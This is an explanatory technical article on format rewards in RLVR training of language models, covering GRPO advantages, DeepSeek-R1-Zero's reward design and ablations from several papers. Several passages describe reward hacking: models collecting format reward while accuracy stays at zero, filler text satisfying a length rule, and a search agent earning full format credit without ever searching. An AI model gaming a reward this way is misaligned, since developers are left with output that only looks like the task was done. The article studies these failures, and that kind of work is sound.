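# Format Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards

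## What is a format reward, and where does it enter training?

A format reward is a part of a language model's training signal that depends on the layout of a response, such as whether the reasoning is between certain tags or the final answer is in a box. It does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Developers use format rewards mostly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model writes attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name RLVR. Its recipe replaced the usual reward model, a second neural network that estimates how much people would like a response, with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise.

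Developers sometimes add a format reward to this scheme, as *ReSyn* (2026) notes in its general description of RLVR. Format rewards became familiar through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek-AI trained with one reward for correct answers and another for putting its reasoning inside tags (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

### How a reward changes a model

Training starts from a base model, a network trained only to continue text from a large collection of documents. Given a mathematics problem, a base model may solve it, move on to a different problem, or reach the right number without clearly stating that it is the answer. Developers usually fix such habits with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Zero RL skips that stage. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as applying RLVR directly to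 a pretrained model. Without fine-tuning on examples of the wanted layout, the model has to get that layout from its existing behavior, the prompt and the reward.

In each training step, the model writes several responses to each problem in a batch. The responses differ because the model picks each next token (a word or a fragment of one) partly at random. A program gives each response a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then compares the responses to the same problem and adjusts the model's weights. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 responses per problem.

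The algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its central quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $r_i$ is the total reward of response $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and the mean is the group's average reward. The standard deviation, std, measures how widely the rewards spread. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) defines it as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Training makes a response's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. GRPO also limits how much a single update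 can change the probabilities, and DeepSeek-AI added a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the advantage of a rare success. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If 8 of 16 responses are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and each correct response has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, the mean falls to about 0.06 and the standard deviation to about 0.24, so the correct response has an advantage of about 3.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. If all 16 rewards are equal, every numerator is zero, and the problem gives the update no direction.

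This formula uses the total reward, so once a developer adds a format reward to an accuracy reward, GRPO treats a high score the same way whichever reward produced it. The formula also gives every token in a response the same advantage, as both *DeepSeekMath* and *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* specify. When a response scores well because of its tags, the update therefore also makes the text between the tags more likely, whether the reasoning there is good or bad.

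### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's template and reward

DeepSeek-AI put every training question into one short template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the user the answer. The reasoning must go between think tags and the answer between answer tags, which are markers in angle brackets that open and close a passage. The template shows this pattern once with placeholder text, followed by the question, and the model writes the rest. The template contains no advice on how to reason. DeepSeek-AI explains that it constrained only the structure so that it could watch the model's own progress without steering the content.

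The accuracy reward measures whether the answer is right. For mathematics, the model has to give its final answer in a specified form, such as inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around its contents. This makes the answer easy for a program to find and compare with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases replace the reference answer.

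The format reward pays for reasoning that stands between think tags. DeepSeek-AI gives the two parts the same weight:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{rule}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{acc}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* says in its introduction that the reward is based "solely" on the correctness of final answers, but this equation also includes a format reward. The description is right that the content of the reasoning isn't rewarded, since neither term judges it. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero could earn some reward for a response without a correct answer, so describing the model as a product of correctness alone is incomplete.

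The recipe also involves two formats. The extractor, the program that finds the final answer in a response, depends on the box. The format check, the program that determines whether a response earns the format reward, depends on the think tags. DeepSeek-AI lists an "answer matcher" and a "format checker" as separate components of its reward software. The role of the answer tags is less clear. The template calls for them, but the description of the format reward names only the think tags, and the example of answer extraction uses the box. The template does not mention a box, so the instruction to use one presumably came with the question.

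*Structure Over Scale* (2026) makes the same division explicit. Its accuracy program deletes the think tags, then takes the last `\boxed{}` and tests whether its contents are mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. A separate format term checks for a closing think tag with some text after it, so a response can pass either test and fail the other.

### The prompt, the extractor and the separate reward

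A training recipe can specify a format in the prompt, rely on it in the extractor, and reward it through a separate reward term. Many recipes do all three. In *Guided-RLVR* (2026), the prompt gives numbered rules for think and answer tags with an example, the extractor reads only the text between the answer tags, and a format reward raises the score for the complete structure and lowers it for any text after that structure. A model trained this way could learn the layout from any of these sources, so it helps to examine the effect of each one alone.

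A model asked to solve 2x + 3 = 7 writes "Subtracting 3 gives 2x = 4" between think tags and "The answer is 2" between answer tags. The answer is correct and the tags are in order, but the answer is not boxed.

| Where format enters | What the program does with this response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt asks for a format | An extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer finds 2 | Accuracy 1 |
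| The extractor depends on a format | An extractor that reads only `\boxed{}` finds nothing | Accuracy 0 |
| A separate term pays for a format | A format check finds think tags followed by answer tags | Format 1, on top of the accuracy score |

The last two rows follow sample code in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library. The sample answer check extracts an empty string when it finds no box, and an empty string never matches the reference answer. The sample format check accepts any response that consists of any text in think tags followed by any text in answer tags. A developer who added the two scores would give this correct response a total of 1, with the point coming from the format check. A response without tags that ended in `\boxed{2}` would also total 1, with the point coming from the answer check.

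#### The prompt

A request in the prompt affects what the model writes but carries no reward itself. It matters because GRPO can only compare responses that the model has produced. If none of the 16 responses in a group contains a think tag, a reward for think tags adds nothing to any of them, so the update has no tagged example to favour. According to the documentation of a similar library, NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards*, developers can choose their own tag names for its format reward but must also specify them in the prompt.

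#### The extractor

Even without a separate format reward, an accuracy reward puts implicit format pressure on the model if its extractor reads answers from only one place, because correct answers anywhere else count as wrong. Suppose four responses all reach the correct answer, but only two put it in a box, and the extractor reads only boxes. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. These advantages differ only because of the box, so GRPO pushes the model towards using it.

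Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured a shift of the kind this pressure would produce. Lyu gave the same multiple-choice questions from outside mathematics to released base models and to models that other groups had trained from them by RLVR, mostly on mathematics. Among outputs with a readable answer, 26.6% of those from the base models contained a `\boxed{}`, compared with 58.3% of those from the trained models. Nearly all the base models' other answers were in plain text, after phrases such as "the answer is". On one question about a runner's average speed, the base model ended with "B) 5 m/s" and the trained model with `\boxed{B}`. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes credits only the trained model. On 500 questions from that test, training raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points when outputs were scored with a box-only extractor, but by 9.8 points when the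 same outputs were scored with an extractor that accepted a stated answer in either form.

Lyu compared finished models and did not retrain any with a different extractor, so his figures show that boxed answers became more common but not why. The increase also depends on how often the base model already boxes its answers. On free-form mathematics problems, 96% to 97% of the readable outputs contained a box both before and after training, so the extractor had almost nothing to change. A larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, showed almost no gain of this kind because its base model already boxed its answers when prompted to.

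#### The separate term

A format reward in the strict sense is a separate term that rewards correct formatting even when the answer is wrong. With an extractor alone, a correct answer in the wrong place can go unrewarded, but an incorrect answer never earns a reward, even if it is in the right place.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) uses both designs. In countdown, an arithmetic puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the reward includes a separate score for think tags followed by answer tags. The reward for three mathematics benchmarks has no such score. The extractor searches the last 300 characters of the response for a number after four hash signs, then for a box, and gives a reward of 1 if the result is correct. This reward still favours a layout, since an answer outside those 300 characters earns nothing, but a response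 cannot earn partial reward for layout alone. Several later training runs also have no separate format score.

### Four outcomes under the equal-weight sum

If the format reward, like the accuracy reward, is either 1 or 0, DeepSeek-AI's sum allows four cases:

| Response | Accuracy reward | Format reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, right format | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct answer, wrong format | 1 | 0 | 1 |
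| Wrong answer, right format | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) uses this scheme and gives the possible totals as 0, 1 and 2. A correct solution without tags and a wrong one with them both score 1. Many later recipes give a smaller reward for format than for a correct answer.

The second row also assumes that the extractor and the format check depend on different parts of the output, as they do for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025), the accuracy reward requires the correct answer to be inside answer tags, and the format reward also depends on those tags. A correct answer outside the tags therefore gets no accuracy reward and, in the table, scores the same as a wrong one.

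The effect of each total on training depends on the other totals in the group. If a group has four responses, one for each row, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the correct, tagged response more likely and the response that fails on both counts less likely. It does not directly reinforce the correct response without tags.

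Suppose a problem is too hard for the model and all four answers are wrong, but two of the responses have the tags. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are ±1. On an easier problem, where all four responses have the tags and two are correct, the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the advantages are again ±1. GRPO standardises both groups to the same scale, so a difference in tags on the hard problem affects the update as strongly as a difference in correctness on the easier one. Early in zero RL, when a base model fails many problems and follows the template only some of the time, much of the training signal can therefore come from differences in tags.

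That can be useful, because it gives the model something to learn before it can solve any problems, but the model may learn nothing more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical training guide, describes runs in which the format reward reaches 1.0 while accuracy stays at exactly zero, and reports that this is the failure people raise most often in community threads. Under GRPO, such a run does not recover by itself. Once every response to a problem has the right format and a wrong answer, every total reward is 1 and all the advantages are zero, so the format reward gives no learning signal. Learning can restart only if a correct answer turns up by chance. The guide draws on practitioners' experience rather than a controlled comparison, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

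### Why developers want the tags

The most practical reason to require a format is that it makes the answer easier to extract reliably. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) gives this reason for asking for think tags and a boxed answer, which separate the reasoning from the answer. A long piece of reasoning contains many numbers, and a loose extractor may pick the wrong one. *What Broke & Why* reports a case in which a model used up its limit of 512 tokens before it reached the boxed answer, and a fallback rule took a number from the middle of the reasoning, which made the model look broken. With a longer limit and an extractor that accepted only the box, the model scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for the untrained base, a difference that the guide regards as noise.

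Tags also mark where one part of a response ends, so that software can treat the parts differently. In a training stage that relies on a reward model, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) discards the reasoning and scores only the text after the closing think tag. A product can use the same boundary to show or hide the reasoning. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, point out that OpenAI did not make the reasoning of its o1 model accessible, whereas DeepSeek-R1 showed its reasoning to users, which let outside researchers study it. DeepSeek-AI justifies the format reward as an aid to interpretability and later analysis.

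The remaining aim is to make the model reason before it answers, which is why the think tags come first in the template.

A format check is usually a pattern match, a program that compares the response with a fixed arrangement of characters. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* illustrates its ready-made check with two sample responses that have the same reasoning and answer. The response with a closing think tag scores 1.0, and the one without it scores 0.0. This kind of check is nearly enough for extracting an answer, since an extractor only needs to find the right marker with something readable inside. When the format is used to hide or display the reasoning, the check can confirm that a boundary exists, but not that the model has put all its reasoning on one side and its answer on the other.

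A pattern match shows very little about whether the model reasoned at all. It can check that the think tags come first and, with an extra rule, that they are not empty. The sample pattern in Hugging Face's trainer documentation has no such rule, so it accepts empty tags. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, to stop the model from writing a few words and going straight to the answer, but 100 characters of filler would also satisfy that rule.

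Zeng and colleagues trained base models only on open-ended tasks such as writing and conversation. Their reward combined a reward model's score with a format reward for using thinking tags followed by answer tags. The models often gave their final answers with no substantive thinking, or with only superficial steps. These tasks had no checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to mathematics, where reasoning helps a model solve difficult problems and so earn the accuracy reward. That incentive to think is separate from the format reward, which gives credit only for the tags around the thinking.

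## Is a separate format reward needed?

Implicit format pressure can be strong enough to teach a format without any separate reward. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known demonstration in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, an open attempt to reproduce the results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference and 0 for anything else. Their grading program looked for the answer only between answer tags.

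Hu and colleagues plotted the share of responses that followed the required reasoning format during training without a format reward. To their surprise, the base model already had a high probability of following the format when given their prompt, and the share rose quickly in the early steps. They concluded that the format is easy to learn and doesn't need its own reward.

In the original paper, Hu and colleagues state that their reward checks only correctness, "without any additional format rewards", but one secondary source describes the recipe inconsistently. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of replication attempts from May 2025, cites it in one passage as an example of training on accuracy alone. In another, the survey wrongly lists it among the projects that reward formatting, and says that its format reward reaches its maximum within about 60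 steps. That figure probably comes from Hu and colleagues' plot of format compliance, which rises and flattens as a reward curve would, but shows a measurement of the responses that was not used in training.

Hu and colleagues also warn against adding more terms. In their preliminary experiments, complicated reward functions were unnecessary and left room for reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing what its designers wanted. They call the simple reward "not only sufficient but optimal". Their training run supports the claim that it is sufficient, but showing that it is optimal would require a matching run with a format reward added. They support that claim with a general argument about loopholes instead.

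Their 32-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the one DeepSeek-AI trained by zero RL from the same base. The survey lists scores of 48.1% against 47.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and 92.2% against 91.6% on MATH500, a broader set of mathematics problems. The two recipes differ in algorithm and training data, so these scores show that a model can reach this level without a format reward, but they don't show that leaving it out helped.

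### How correct answers teach the tags

A little algebra shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose that a model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$, whether or not it uses the tags. Let $e$ be the probability that the extractor still finds a correct answer when the tags are missing, and let $w$ be the size of a separate reward for the tags. Using the tags then raises the expected reward by

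$$(p + w) - pe = p(1 - e) + w$$

In Open-Reasoner-Zero, $w$ was 0 and $e$ was close to 0, so the tags were worth about $p$. On a problem that the model solves half the time, that is 0.5 per response, half the reward for a correct answer. A separate format reward would have added to an already strong incentive, and it would have rewarded tags on wrong answers too.

This pressure applies only to the parts of the format that the extractor needs. The layout described in the prompt also includes a closing think tag, but Hu and colleagues' reward doesn't depend on it. Because training makes a whole successful response more likely, a model that usually closes the think tag just before opening the answer tag can still learn to do both more often. But the reward wouldn't correct a model that usually left the think tag open.

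Hu and colleagues also made the task easy in several ways:

- Their prompt describes the tags, shows them in place, and then repeats that the answer must go inside answer tags. It ends with an opening think tag, so the model never has to produce that one.
- They sampled 64 responses to each problem, which gives a rare success many chances to appear.
- They removed problems with a pass rate of zero before training.
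- They kept a set of about 13,000 especially hard problems, on which the 32B model had solved fewer than 4 attempts in 64, for the last 100 of its 1,200 steps. By then the model had long since learned the layout.

All of this raises $p$ or the initial share of tagged responses. The result is therefore good evidence about a capable base model given a detailed prompt and solvable problems, but weaker evidence about other setups.

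### SimpleRL-Zoo's strict penalty

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that format rewards can do damage. (They are not the Tencent team, also led by a Zeng and a Huang, that trained models on open-ended tasks.) They ran zero RL on ten base models from several families, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose for every model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B went from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen-2.5-7B from 40.3% to 55.2%.

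Zeng and colleagues compared the default reward for these two models with a stricter one, which gave −1 to any response that broke the format, such as by not boxing the final answer. Under the strict reward, Llama's responses grew rapidly longer early in training while its accuracy didn't improve, and the run eventually collapsed. Qwen followed the format from the start and did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues attribute the harm to lost exploration. Many base models can't follow a format reliably at the beginning, so the strict reward penalizes correct attempts as well as wrong ones.

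The size of the penalty matters a lot here. The table shows the reward for each of four kinds of response under four schemes. The number in brackets is the response's advantage in a group that contains one response of each kind. Under the strict scheme, boxed answers are assumed to keep their default scores of 1 and 0.

| Response | Correctness only, lenient extractor | Correctness only, box-only extractor | Accuracy plus format, equal weights | −1 for any format failure |
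|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | 1 (+1.0) | 1 (+1.7) | 2 (+1.4) | 1 (+1.5) |
| Correct, not boxed | 1 (+1.0) | 0 (−0.6) | 1 (0) | −1 (−0.9) |
| Wrong, boxed | 0 (−1.0) | 0 (−0.6) | 1 (0) | 0 (+0.3) |
| Wrong, not boxed | 0 (−1.0) | 0 (−0.6) | 0 (−1.4) | −1 (−0.9) |

Only the last scheme ranks a wrong answer in a box above a correct answer outside one. The effect is worse for a model that seldom uses the box. Zeng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem. If seven have no box and the eighth has a wrong answer in a box, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4, including any that solved the problem. A weak model would produce many such groups early in training, and each would reinforce writing a box over solving the problem.

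The experiment therefore tests a harsh format rule, which overrides the accuracy reward and can rank wrong answers above correct ones. It gives little reason to expect the same collapse from a small format bonus that keeps every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. It does count against the common belief that, because formatting is easy, a format rule can only help.

Two details complicate the explanation, and the first is the prompt. Llama's default prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning but not for a boxed answer. Zeng and colleagues used it because they had found that a more complex prompt, which does ask for a box, made weaker models produce irrelevant text and destabilised their training. If the strict run kept the simple prompt, Llama lost reward for omitting a box that the prompt didn't request. If it used the complex prompt instead, that prompt may have caused part of the trouble.

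Lost exploration can't easily explain Qwen's late decline, because by then nearly every response has a box, so the penalty rarely applies and the strict reward is almost the same as the default one. Long responses may have become riskier. A response that hits the 8,192-token limit used in these experiments ends before it reaches a box and would score −1, whereas a complete but wrong response would score 0. That difference would favour shorter reasoning, which is what the length curve shows, though Zeng and colleagues do not test this explanation.

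A correctness-only reward does not guarantee a stable run either. Mistral-7B-v0.1, another of the ten models, had no format penalty but still ended up writing long passages of incoherent text in mixed languages. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on harder problems, its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate, as Llama's did under the strict reward. The researchers attribute this to a lack of responses that earned any reward. A harsh format rule and overly hard problems can each cause this shortage, which may explain both failures.

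### When accuracy alone gives no push towards the format

Implicit pressure fails when $p(1 - e)$ is zero, which happens if the model never solves the problem or if the extractor finds the answer just as well without the format.

The best argument for a separate format reward in zero RL is that it shortens the period in which correct answers go unrewarded, as an example with hard problems shows. Suppose a base model solves these problems in 5% of its attempts and puts 20% of its responses in the right tags, independently of each other. Open-Reasoner-Zero's reward requires both, so only 1% of responses earn anything. With 64 responses to a problem, the chance that at least one earns the reward is 47%. With 5 responses it is 5%, and the model learns nothing from the other 95% of groups because all their rewards are zero. If a separate reward pays for the tags, 67% of groups of 5 contain both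 tagged and untagged responses and so teach the format. Once the model has learned the tags, it earns the accuracy reward on all of its correct answers, so 5% of its responses earn that reward instead of 1%.

A reward with too little contrast can also leave a fine-tuned model at a mediocre level of format compliance. *SEVA* (2026) trains a model to check whether sources support a claim and to report its findings in a fixed structure. After supervised fine-tuning, 72% of its outputs had the right format. Another 350 steps of GRPO with a reward of either 1 or 0 left compliance at about 72%, because the advantages were too weak to change the model. With a more detailed reward that scored parts of the process, compliance reached 100%. The two rewards differed in much more than their treatment of format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a format reward, but it does show that 350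 steps of reinforcement learning can fail to improve format compliance.

With a lenient extractor, the reward doesn't favor any particular layout. This may be harmless if the extractor is accurate. SimpleRL-Zoo, for example, trained Llama successfully with a plain prompt. It becomes a problem when other software needs a particular layout that the extractor doesn't require.

A correctness reward often doesn't enforce think tags, because a program can read the final answer even when the reasoning before it is missing. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) provides the most direct test, using judges, which are models that compare two answers and decide which is better. The researchers ran GRPO twice from the same fine-tuned model, once with a format reward and once without, and kept every other setting the same. Without the format reward, the judge tended to give its verdict without the intermediate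 reasoning.

Removing the format reward had mixed effects on the verdicts. The researchers' main measure of bias, where lower is better, rose from 10.8% to 13.6%. Agreement with the reference verdicts fell on two general benchmarks, from 79.7% to 77.9% on RewardBench and from 49.7% to 42.9% on JudgeBench. On two others, RMB and RM-Bench, the judge did better without the format reward, by 2.7 and 1.6 points. The format reward therefore preserved the reasoning but did not improve the verdicts on every benchmark. A developer who wants reasoning for people to read may accept that, but one who only wants accurate verdicts has less reason to use the format reward.

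### Search agents

The case for a format reward seems strongest for tool use, because software has to act on the format in the middle of a response. A search agent, which is a model that can query a search engine while it reasons, writes each query between search tags. The surrounding program runs the search and returns the results between information tags. If the model gets the search tags wrong, no search takes place. The accuracy reward puts some indirect pressure on the model to write these tags correctly, since an agent with search results should answer more questions correctly, but this pressure is weak on questions that the model can answer from memory.

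Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, a follow-up to Search-R1, which rewarded only correct final answers. With a format weight of $\lambda_f$, a correct, well-formed response earns 1, a correct but malformed one earns $1 - \lambda_f$, a wrong but well-formed one earns $\lambda_f$, and a wrong, malformed one earns 0. They used a weight of 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models. Because both weights are below 0.5, correct answers always earn more than wrong ones, unlike in SimpleRL-Zoo's strict scheme.

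They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, each in a base version and an "instruct" version already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained each model with GRPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that compares rewards with the predictions of a second network. They ran each of these twelve combinations without the format reward and then with it. The table shows both results in that order, as average percent accuracy over seven question-answering datasets.

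| Model size | Base, PPO | Base, GRPO | Instruct, PPO | Instruct, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30.3 → 38.9 | 31.2 → 38.2 | 32.5 → 33.4 | 33.6 → 31.9 |
| 7B | 43.1 → 43.4 | 35.0 → 42.0 | 38.5 → 37.0 | 39.6 → 37.8 |
| 14B | 47.9 → 45.9 | 46.2 → 49.1 | 43.3 → 45.6 | 44.6 → 47.1 |

Jin and colleagues say that the format reward "consistently improves" the final model, especially when training starts from a base model. Their results support the claim about base models better than the claim of consistent improvement. With the reward, accuracy rises in eight of the twelve pairs and falls in the other four. It rises in five of the six base-model pairs, and the average change across all six is a gain of 4.0 points. It rises in three of the six instruct-model pairs, where the average change is only 0.1 points. This fits the idea that instruct models already follow the format, but the 14B models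 are an exception, since both instruct versions gain accuracy and the base version trained with PPO loses 2 points.

Three of the base-model gains are 7 points or more. The 3B base model trained with PPO improved by only 2.2 points on Natural Questions, where questions usually need a single search. It improved much more on datasets whose questions require several facts, and on one of these, Bamboogle, its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 32.3%. An agent would gain most on such questions from learning to search repeatedly without breaking the format. The 7B base model trained with GRPO also gained 7 points, but its run without the format reward had scored unusually low. The same model trained with PPO reached 43.1% when rewarded only for correct answers, so the format reward here did more to make up for a poor run than to raise the best accuracy the model could reach.

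The comparison is also slightly biased towards the format reward. Jin and colleagues tried four weights and kept the best one for each model size, whereas the reward without a format term has no weight to tune. Picking the best of four runs will usually produce a somewhat higher score even if the weight has no effect. This could easily account for a gain of one or two points, but not 7 or 8.

They also report that larger format weights made training converge faster. Their evidence is the training reward curve, which includes the format term. Since the agent learns format faster than search, a larger format weight would make the curve rise earlier even if the agent learned to answer questions at the same speed.

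Jin and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model specialised in long reasoning, under the same conditions as the 7B base model. It rarely called the search engine at the start, and with GRPO its training collapsed, leaving it at 10.0% accuracy, against 42.0% for the base model. The 42.0% comes from the run with a format reward, so the reasoning model presumably had one too. That reward would not have helped much, because the format check accepts reasoning followed directly by an answer. A model can therefore earn the full format reward without ever learning to search.

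*Atlas* (2026) reports a larger loss in a system where a model learns to send parts of a task to other models and tools. Without the format reward, average accuracy fell from 59.4% to 53.3%. On AIME 2024, the drop was 10 points, equivalent to three of the 30 problems. The system's developers attribute the loss to broken tool syntax and poor ordering of reasoning and actions. Training with only the other rewards still raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 53.3%, roughly three quarters of the full improvement.

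### Later ablations and the problem of extraction

In a May 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no rigorous ablation (an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest in place) showing that format rewards work. Jin and colleagues published an ablation the same month, and several others followed in 2026, including the tests on judges and in *Atlas*. Most are short checks in papers on other topics, and their results conflict.

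Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STVG-R1*, found that a separate format reward had almost no effect. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and video, to find when and where a described object appears in a video. Their reward is the sum of scores for the time interval, the object, and the use of think and answer tags. Removing the tag score left the training curves nearly identical, which they attribute to the model already being able to use such tags. Their accuracy reward probably contributed too. It gives partial credit for a time interval that overlaps the true one, so a properly formatted response usually gets some reward, and the implicit pressure to follow the format is strong from the start.

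Multilingual mathematics gave the opposite result. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* trains instruct models on reasoning in several languages. Removing the format reward lowered the 7B model's overall score on a multilingual test from 75.9% to 71.7%, below the 73.0% of an ordinary GRPO run. The 3B model fell from 64.7% to 61.6%. But that format reward requires at least 100 characters of reasoning as well as the tags, so the drop may come from shorter reasoning.

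Most other effects are small. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that removing the format reward did less harm than removing the reward for good recommendations, and describes the format reward mainly as a way to stabilise training and prevent invalid outputs. In *ATLAS* (2026), an unrelated project with a similar name that trains models to reason about images, removing the format reward lowered average accuracy on a visual benchmark from 51.3% to 50.0%. Removing a penalty for repeating certain special tokens lowered it by more than three times as much.

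*ATLAS* reports that its accuracy dropped because, without the format reward, the model was less reliable at producing final answers that the scoring program could read. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from correct answers written in the wrong place, and the model's understanding of images could be unchanged. The same doubt applies to any ablation that scores both models with one strict extractor, because the extractor puts the model trained without a format reward at a disadvantage unrelated to its reasoning.

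A better test would score both models' outputs twice, once with the strict extractor and once with a lenient one that accepts any clearly stated answer. If the gap disappeared under the lenient extractor, the format reward taught only presentation. If it remained, the format reward helped the model solve problems, perhaps because more of its correct attempts were rewarded during training. Lyu used this method to compare boxed and plain answers from finished models. Until it is applied to a format ablation, the 6-point gap in *Atlas* and the 1.3-point gap in *ATLAS* are evidence that a format reward makes a system more usable, which matters in practice, but weaker evidence that it makes the model better at the task.

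### The conditions for leaving it out or adding it

The case against a separate format reward is strongest for mathematics with a capable base model, a clear prompt and an extractor that reads only the required place. Under those conditions, the accuracy reward already encourages the model to learn the format, and a format reward mostly adds a way to score without a correct answer. Open-Reasoner-Zero met all these conditions. A developer can check for them before training by sampling responses from the base model and counting how many are both correct and readable by the extractor. If most groups contain at least one such response and at least one failure, the accuracy reward can provide a training signal.

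A separate reward is easier to justify if that count is close to zero but some responses have the right format. It is also the natural choice when the format serves a purpose the accuracy reward doesn't cover, such as keeping a judge's reasoning visible, or when a tool requires exact syntax. If no response has the right format, neither reward will help, and the developer has to change the prompt or fine-tune the model on examples first.

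Fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning can also hurt its final performance. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on general instruction data for different numbers of steps before reinforcement learning. Without fine-tuning, the model averaged 49.6% on mathematics after reinforcement learning. With 10 steps of fine-tuning it averaged 48.2%, with 20 steps 44.6%, and with 4,000 steps 34.0%. The fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary short solutions and conversations, so examples of long reasoning might do less harm. For a base model that gets the format right only occasionally, a modest format reward may be less harmful than thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

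Developers have not settled on one answer. According to the survey, Open-Reasoner-Zero was among the projects that rewarded accuracy alone, while Logic-RL and DeepScaleR, two other replication projects, were among those that took format into account. Late in 2025, Zeng and colleagues at Tencent kept a separate format reward in their zero RL recipe, adding 0.5 for the right tags to an accuracy reward of 1 or −1. This fits the conditions above, because their open-ended tasks have no reference answer and so no extractor to enforce the tags. *STVG-R1* also kept its format reward, even though its own ablation had found that the reward made almost no difference.

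## What does a format reward teach on its own?

Most ablations remove the format reward and keep the accuracy reward. The opposite experiment keeps only the format reward, so a wrong answer in the right layout earns as much as a correct one. Any change in accuracy is then a side effect of learning the format or of the training process. In such experiments, Qwen mathematics models became much more accurate, while a small general-purpose model lost nearly all its accuracy.

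### Training on valid boxes

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if it contained a `\boxed{}` with valid mathematics inside, and 0 otherwise. They used SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, to check whether the contents were valid. `\boxed{\frac{3}{2}}` passed, while an empty box and `\boxed{x +* 2}` failed. The reward did not depend on the question, so `\boxed{1}` passed for every question.

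They trained models with GRPO, sampling eight responses to each problem. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 17,000 problems, mostly from competitions, or from the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset. For comparison, they ran the same training with a reward for matching the reference answer.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH500 and two sets of contest problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Decoding was greedy, meaning the model always picked the most probable next token. Training on DeepScaleR raised average accuracy from 36.6% to 51.6% with the format reward and to 53.0% with true answers. Training on the MATH problems instead raised it to 50.8% and 52.1%. In both cases, the format reward reproduced a little over nine tenths of the gain without using any reference answers.

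Most of that gain came early. For about the first 15 steps, the accuracy curves of the two runs nearly coincided, and Xin and colleagues attribute about 85% of the total improvement to this phase. The format-only run then barely improved, even after 100 steps. Saturation, in which nearly every response earns the reward, would produce such a plateau.

The results for other models varied more. The table gives average accuracy on the same three tests after training on DeepScaleR. The last column divides the gain from the format reward by the gain from true answers.

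| Model | Untrained | Format only | True answers | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
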